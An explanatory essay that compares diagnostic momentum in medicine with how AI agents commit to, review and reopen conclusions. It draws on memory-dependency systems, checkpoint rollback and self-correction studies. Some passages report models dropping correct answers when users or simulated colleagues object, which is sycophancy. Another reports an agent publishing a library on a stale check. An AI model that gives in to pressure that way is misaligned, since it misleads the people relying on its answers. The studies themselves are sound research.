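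Few medical labels are as easy to check as "allergic to penicillin". A doctor can test it directly by giving the patient penicillin and watching for a reaction. The dose is cheap, most of the answer is clear within an hour, and the test does little harm to low-risk patients. A diagnosis of dementia depends more on judgement and on how the patient changes over months. Heart failure has a good test, but it required a machine and a cardiologist who was free to read the result.

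Despite these advantages, the test often goes unused. Dore and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of patients believed the label was permanent and only 4% of primary care providers referred low-risk patients for testing.

A negative test also doesn't remove every copy of the label. For *Risk of Self-Reported Penicillin Allergy Despite Removal of Penicillin Allergy Label* (2024), Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues telephoned 351 PALACE patients six months after their allergy had been ruled out. Of these, 23 (6.6%) still considered themselves allergic and 34 (9.7%) were avoiding penicillin. Eighteen of the 23 had a reason to think they were allergic, having reported a rash or another problem after the test or a later course of antibiotics, but the other five had reported no such problem. The trial had given every patient a letter about the result, but only about four in five remembered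 getting it.

### Recording what a conclusion depends on

An agent's conclusions spread in the same way, into plans, notes and drafts. To withdraw a conclusion properly, the agent needs a record of what it built on it. The computer scientist Jon Doyle addressed this problem in 1979 with the truth maintenance system, a program that stores the reasons for each belief. *PACMI* (2026) explains that when a reason fails, such a system also withdraws the beliefs that relied on it.

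For the nightly report, the plan to "raise the time limit" depends on "the database is slow", but "the backup starts at 02:00" does not. If the database turns out to be fast, the system withdraws the plan and keeps the backup time. PACMI applies this idea to the memory of language models and adds that withdrawn records shouldn't be deleted. The old conclusion is still the right answer to a question about what the agent believed last week.

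*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly an agent can do without such a record. In one simulated history, an agent checks a software library that relies on a component signed with a digital key, and the library passes. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked, and six sessions after that asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory still contains the passing result, which was correct at the time, so the agent publishes the library.

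The Tether system saves the exact versions of everything that a passing result depends on. Before the agent reads its memory, a program searches the whole store for failures. If anything a result depends on has failed or has a newer version, the program changes the result from "passed" to "unsettled", and the agent can then check it again.

Agents with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62% of the objects that had failed because of something they depended on. Agents with Tether published 0.3% of them, and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Cancelling every stored result after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether, so the main benefit of Tether's more precise records was less repeated work.

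Tether's advantage shrank when the agent learned about the dependencies and the results in different sessions. The agent then published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the affected objects. The experiment also gave agents a check that was always right, so an unsettled result was as easy to resolve as a suspected penicillin allergy.

In real conversations, people often don't say which facts depend on others. *TRACE* (2026) uses one step to look for old memories that new information might affect and another to decide whether it does. For example, a change of destination might cancel a travel plan, but a general discussion of trains should not. Both steps rely on a language model's judgement, so the system can miss a connection.

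Dependency records alone would not have corrected the elderly woman's misdiagnosis of heart failure, because the findings that supported it were accurate. Her pro-BNP was high and the vessels in her lungs looked congested. A system that reopens a conclusion only when its premises fail would have kept that diagnosis, so it also needs to respond to evidence against the conclusion itself.

### How DeepRewind decides when to commit

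*DeepRewind* combines dependency records with a trigger of this kind. It adds a four-step control system to Open Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports.

1. **Build a graph.** The system records sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, plans and draft passages, with links that show which items support, contradict or depend on others.
2. **Score the commitment.** Before the agent accepts a claim, a language model predicts how doing so would change the graph. The system estimates how risky the commitment is and blocks it if the score is above 0.35.
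3. **Watch for a trigger.** After accepting a claim, the system looks for strong contradictory evidence from a reliable source. It withdraws the claim if such evidence arrives and the calculated belief in the claim falls below 0.5.
4. **Roll back what depended on it.** The system marks affected plans and drafts as out of date but keeps findings that have independent support.

The score combines three quantities between 0 and 1. Narrowing measures how far the commitment would concentrate belief on fewer hypotheses. Information loss is the share of the evidence that contradicts the claim, weighted by reliability. Recovery cost reflects how much work the agent would have to redo if the claim failed. The system averages them and then reduces the result according to trigger coverage, the estimated chance that later research would expose a contradiction:

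risk = average of the three × (1 − trigger coverage)

Suppose narrowing is 0.9 and the other two are each 0.6, so the average is 0.7. If trigger coverage is 0.2, the risk is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the system blocks the claim. The agent can then look for more evidence or keep other hypotheses open. If coverage were 0.5, the risk would be exactly 0.35 and the system would accept the same claim. An uncertain conclusion is therefore more acceptable when the agent is likely to discover a mistake.

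The formula has a weakness that matters for diagnostic momentum. If the agent has found no evidence against a claim, information loss is zero, even if it never looked for any. The average can then be at most 0.67, and with the default coverage of 0.5, the risk can't exceed 0.33. The system would therefore accept the claim however much it narrowed the search. The paper's review of failures found that reliable but incomplete evidence could lead the agent to commit too early.

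Repeated evidence can also keep the trigger from firing. The system weights each piece of evidence by multiplying its strength by its source's reliability, then adds the support for a claim and subtracts the evidence against it. Suppose three web pages support a claim, each with a strength and reliability of 0.8. Together they add 1.92, while a contradiction with a strength of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.95 subtracts about 0.86. If the claim started at even odds, belief would stay above 0.5 and the system would keep the claim. That may be reasonable if the pages are independent, but if all three copied one press release, the system would have counted the same evidence three times.

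### Did DeepRewind's agents reopen conclusions or avoid them?

The researchers tested DeepRewind with four language models on two sets of 100 research tasks. They measured recall, the share of expected findings that a report included, and precision, the share of a report's findings that matched the expected ones. On average, recall rose by 3.6 percentage points and precision by 3.1. The reports were still far from complete, as the best recall was 40.3%, with GPT-5.4.

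The paper also reports a 59.1% fall in premature commitments, meaning accepted claims that later evidence in the same run contradicted. The figure matches the pooled results of three experiments that gave the agent different starting beliefs, all using the older model GPT-4o. When the agent began with the least plausible of five beliefs, for example, the rate fell from 46.4% to 20.2%. A wrong claim counts as premature only if the agent later finds strong evidence against it, so this measure, like the comparison of hospital diagnoses, misses errors that are never discovered.

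The researchers removed the parts one at a time to see which ones helped. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, with recall from one of the two sets of tasks.

| Version | Recall | Premature commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 16.2% | 31.7% |
| Rollback without blocking | 17.8% | 31.2% |
| Blocking without rollback | 19.0% | 14.5% |
| Full DeepRewind | 19.6% | 13.1% |

Most of the improvement came from blocking claims before the agent accepted them. Rollback could hardly reduce the number of premature commitments, because a claim still counts as premature after the agent withdraws it. But rollback also improved recall less than blocking did, adding 1.6 points on its own and 0.6 points when combined with blocking. DeepRewind is therefore better evidence for delaying a conclusion than for reopening one.

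The tasks include no correct answers for how much a commitment should narrow the search or how much work it would take to undo, so nobody checked the system's predictions. The scores may be poor estimates that still happen to delay enough bad claims. The researchers also chose the best of a few settings, so the results could be worse on new tasks. Rollback also leaves a draft passage in place if the graph doesn't link it to the failed claim.

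### Going back to a checkpoint

Rolling back an agent's claims or its conversation doesn't restore the files it has changed. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's context and working files together before each decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint, write a summary of what it has learned and continue from there.

In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of images, six of them deliberately damaged. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files. An agent without checkpoints tried to recreate them but could not match the originals. Agents that started over recovered the files but lost their repairs to the library, and none finished the task in 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the mistake, kept its repairs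 and finished the task.

Across 82 engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Removing any one part lowered the rate sharply, to 65.9% when the old context stayed in place, 51.2% without the summary and 43.9% when the files stayed changed. In the last case the agent did worse than if it had never gone back, which fits the earlier warning about deleting the record of a mistake whose effects remain.

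The tasks suited the method because Zhuang and colleagues built them around ordinary operations that are often hard to reverse, and because the agent learned after each submission which requirement it had failed. On an existing set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. An agent with a wrong diagnosis may get no message that anything is wrong, so it would have no reason to use a checkpoint.

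Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, deal with this by scheduling reviews. A language model checks the agent's progress at intervals, and sooner if the last review raised concerns. The agent can also trigger a review. If a review leads to a rollback, the system looks for the latest checkpoint that would remove the cause of the failure, to keep as much good work as possible. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points on three sets of long tasks.

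Yu and colleagues also separate lessons from claims about the current state. Suppose the agent raises the report's time limit to 30 minutes, sees the report fail again and returns to an earlier checkpoint. It should keep the lesson that a 30-minute limit did not help, but discard the note that the limit is now 30 minutes, because going back restored the old limit. The wording of the lesson matters because a summary that called the database "even slower than expected" would carry the original guess into the restored context.

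Restoring a checkpoint can't undo everything an agent has done. AgentRewind can restore files in the agent's workspace, but it can't reverse requests to outside services. If the agent has already emailed the company's engineers to blame the database, someone has to send them a correction.

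## When does reopening a conclusion do harm?

A doctor or agent who reconsiders a correct conclusion may replace it with a wrong one. In the Swiss studies, about nine in ten emergency diagnoses matched the final one, so anyone reviewing all of them would have far more chances to introduce an error than to correct one. In the Basel trial, *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, 94% of the students who were given the correct diagnosis got it right, so a review could have improved very few of their answers.

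Whether a review helps depends on how many conclusions are wrong, what proportion of those it corrects (the repair rate), and what proportion of the right ones it replaces with wrong ones (the damage rate).

net benefit = share wrong × repair rate − share right × damage rate

Suppose a review repairs 40% of wrong conclusions and damages 5% of right ones. If 20% of conclusions are wrong, it repairs 8 in every 100 and damages 4, a gain of 4 percentage points. If only 5% are wrong, it repairs 2 and damages 4.75, a loss of 2.75 points. The gains and losses balance when about 11% of conclusions are wrong, which is the damage rate divided by the sum of the two rates (5 ÷ 45).

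The Swiss figures (10% and 12%) fall on either side of this break-even point, so such a review would change overall accuracy there by only about half a percentage point. At 20 minutes per patient, as with the pocket card in Illinois, reviewing 100 patients would take 33 hours, correct about four errors, and create about as many new ones.

### What does a review cost patients?

Damage rates can be much higher than 5%. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, gave 186 students four written cases. Some students gave only their first impression. The others gave a first diagnosis, then considered two or six alternatives through structured reflection before choosing a final one. They changed 70 diagnoses, 30 from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong.

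By a rough calculation, these students corrected about 13% of their wrong diagnoses and replaced about 20% of their right ones with wrong ones. At those rates, reflection would help only if more than about 60% of first diagnoses were wrong. The students may have made more harmful changes than corrections by chance, but the experiment showed no sign of a benefit. They listed the right diagnosis among the possibilities in about 70% of cases but chose it in only about 42%. Lambe and colleagues suggest that students may already reason analytically when asked for a first impression, in which case reflection would add little.

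Reopening a diagnosis may do less harm when the physician is experienced. ALiEM, an emergency medicine education website, summarises a study in which physicians gave one diagnosis halfway through a case of coronary heart disease and another at the end. Less experienced physicians were more likely than experienced ones to abandon the correct diagnosis, but the two groups were about equally likely to correct a wrong one. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes an experiment in which deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases and students less accurate.

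Reconsidering can also help a lot when most first diagnoses are wrong. In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, Bass, Geddes and colleagues (2013) asked nine kidney specialists to diagnose cases from the early findings, then analyse the remaining findings and diagnose the cases again. Their accuracy rose from 31% to 66%. But the specialists had more evidence the second time, so the study doesn't show how much the analysis itself contributed.

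A review that leads to new tests can harm patients even if the diagnosis doesn't change. A scan may reveal something unrelated to the reason for ordering it, and the doctor may then order more tests to investigate it. *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey* (Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 376 US internists about such chains of follow-up care. Of these doctors, 87% said that a chain had harmed at least one of their patients. Psychological harm was the most common kind, reported by 68% of doctors, while 16% reported physical harm. About 77% had seen a chain lead to an invasive test.

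These are percentages of doctors, so they do not show how often patients are harmed. The survey also covered unexpected findings in general, not diagnostic reviews. Of the doctors, 91% had seen a chain lead to an important discovery, but 31% saw fruitless chains at least monthly, while 15% saw useful ones that often. Breast screening involves a similar trade-off. In the Dutch programme, blind second reading led to about five extra recalls for each extra cancer found at screening.

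### Do newer models improve their answers when they look again?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Newer models often do improve their answers, but how much depends on the model and the task.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked models to revise their answers without any new information. Averaged across models, revision improved results on every set of tasks. It worked best on logic puzzles that required finding values to satisfy a list of conditions. Such solutions are hard to find but easy to check. On these puzzles, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors and rarely spoiled a correct answer.

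In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) set a problem closer to an inherited diagnosis. An agent had to choose the best of four designs for a computer system, using a simulator that recommended one. The researchers had altered one calculation in the simulator. The alteration always distorted its predictions but made the recommendation wrong in only half the problems. After the agent chose, the researchers asked it in a second message to review its choice and name any flaw in the simulator that mattered.

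*AhaPro* (2026) compared the first answer a model favoured for a Chinese picture puzzle with its final answer, to study changes of answer within a single piece of reasoning. The table gives repair and damage rates calculated from the published results of all three studies. The last column shows how many first answers would have to be wrong for the review to repair as many answers as it damages, if both rates stayed constant.

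| Model | Task | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged | Break-even share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Multiple-choice reasoning | 20% | 38% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Multiple-choice reasoning | 25% | 3% | 12% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Picture puzzles | 23% | 6% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Flawed simulator | 20% | 17% | 46% |
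| GPT-5.6 Sol | Flawed simulator | 36% | 11% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Flawed simulator | 67% | 1% | 1% |

A review can look much better in a test than it would in use. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 12 points from its review in the simulator test, where about half its first choices were wrong. If only 10% had been wrong, and it had corrected wrong choices and abandoned right ones at the same rates, it would have lost more than 6 points. GPT-6 Astra would still have gained about 6, so the strongest models may be able to review their work much more freely. Some of these gains came from reading files the agents had skipped, not just from reconsidering. GPT-5.6 Sol had read the altered code in 4% of conversations after its first attempt and in 80% by the end of the review.

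Hwang and colleagues also told some agents to check the simulator's code before making their first choice. With this instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol made the right final choice in 59 of the 87 attempts where the recommendation was wrong, up from 34. But where the recommendation was right, its number of correct final choices fell from 76 to 60. If 90% of the recommendations had been right, its overall accuracy would have dropped from about 83% to 69%. The instruction may have led the model to suspect that something was wrong, much as the instruction to seek counter-evidence may have led MiniMax M2.5 away from correct answers.

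Finding a flaw does not by itself justify changing a conclusion. Across all 13 models, about a quarter of the responses that correctly identified the simulator's flaw still chose the wrong design. Some kept a bad recommendation, and others dropped a good one that the flaw did not affect. In a smaller test, it seemed to help when the researchers instead asked agents whether the flaw affected all the designs equally and whether any evidence overturned the leading design's advantage. Correct choices rose from 108 to 119 out of 120 where the recommendation was right, and from 71 to 75 where it was wrong. For the failed nightly report, the equivalent question would be whether a gap in the database log makes a locked table more likely than a slow database.

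### Can a model be too stubborn and too easily swayed?

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found both faults in the same models. They asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again, either showing or hiding its first answer. In some cases they also gave it the answer and stated accuracy of another model, which they had invented so that they could control the advice.

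The main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 33% when it could not. With its answer visible and no advice, it never changed its answer, and it became more confident although it had received no new information. When the researchers replaced its answer with a wrong one in an easier task, it rejected that answer about three-quarters of the time, so it was not simply copying what it saw.

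Yet Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. When it could not see its earlier answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence, on average, 2.6 times as much as it should have. Advice that agreed with it had almost exactly the right effect. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to about 63%, so it should keep its answer. A fall 2.6 times as large would take its confidence below 40% and make it switch.

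This complicates the case for hiding an earlier conclusion from a reviewer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, it changed that answer after opposing advice 85% of the time, compared with 39% when it could, and became much less confident in the original answer than the evidence justified. When the answer was visible, Gemma's bias toward it partly offset its overreaction to opposing advice, so its confidence was closer to correct. A reviewer who hasn't seen the first conclusion may therefore need to be shielded from other people's opinions too. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck more to visible answers, but all these models are now old, and the test questions, which were about latitudes, required little reasoning.

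Disagreement alone can also do more harm than good. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models gave up about 42% of their correct answers when a user objected, but corrected only 13% of their wrong ones. At those rates, objecting to every answer would improve accuracy only if more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small open models the answers of six simulated colleagues. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 63% of their correct answers, compared with 16% when the colleagues were divided. When all six were right, the models corrected 52% of their wrong answers, up from 33%. The two effects are not quite comparable, because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. The colleagues also gave no reasons that could have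 helped a model solve a question it had missed. Asking the models to reflect made them less likely to change any answer, right or wrong.

*Who Flips?* (2026) found that plausible but wrong arguments led models to change correct answers more often on moral disputes, security studies and law than on mathematics, where a model can more easily check the argument.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found that newer models reacted very differently to the same objections. On an arithmetic task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation when challenged, and most of the recalculations ended in the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often switched answers without showing any work and, when a user stated the opposite answer, gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Counting how often a model changes its answer therefore wouldn't distinguish useful correction from giving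 in.

Written reasons can protect a correct conclusion. When Sonnet's earlier answer included the full calculation, objections raised the rate at which it abandoned a correct answer by only 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 17 to 32 when the earlier answer gave just the result. A faulty calculation also protected a wrong answer, but Sonnet still corrected it in 57% of replies to one kind of challenge and 38% to another, while abandoning a sound calculation in only 6% and 4%. The protection for correct answers was uncertain on new problems, so the result is encouraging for detailed handoff notes but not yet reliable.

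### Switching too often

A reasoning model can also drop a promising approach before working it through, even when no one has criticized it. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) calls this underthinking. In one example, a model went through 25 lines of thought in a single solution. Models switched approaches more often on harder problems.

*SmartSwitch* (2025) found more underthinking, or hasty switching between approaches, in wrong answers than in right ones. The switching may not have caused the errors, because a hard problem could cause both. *SmartSwitch* criticizes only hasty switching, since a model must be able to leave a failing approach. *SteadyThought* (2026) reports that models often reach a reliable line of thought early but keep switching, and it trains them to stay with promising approaches. This training would need care in an agent that already commits too early, because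 a promising approach can be wrong.

### When is a review worth its cost?

The best-tested reason to review a conclusion is that a decisive check exists. Some of the evidence comes from Stav and colleagues' logic puzzles. On a varied set of reasoning tasks, revision also tended to help more when the answers were easier to verify. The official directory helped Kwon's agents because it gave them such a check.

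If the repair and damage rates stay roughly the same, a review is also more worthwhile where errors are common, but it is hard to know where that is. An agent could review its work whenever it reports low confidence, but Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, gives a reason to doubt this signal. A confident agent may be committed to its answer without being correct. A failed repair or a missing test result is probably a better reason to review.

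The case for checking before a hard-to-undo action rests on reasoning, not on a direct test. Suppose the agent's diagnosis of the nightly report has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a five-minute check would catch 80% of wrong diagnoses but change 1% of right ones to wrong ones. If acting on a wrong diagnosis wastes one hour, the check saves about four minutes on average and takes five, so the agent should try the repair without checking. If a wrong repair would delete data that takes 20 hours to rebuild, the same check saves about 80 minutes on average, after subtracting the five minutes it takes.

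None of these studies compared agents that review only at such points with agents that review at every step or not at all. A fair comparison would need starting conclusions that are mostly correct, as they are in a hospital.
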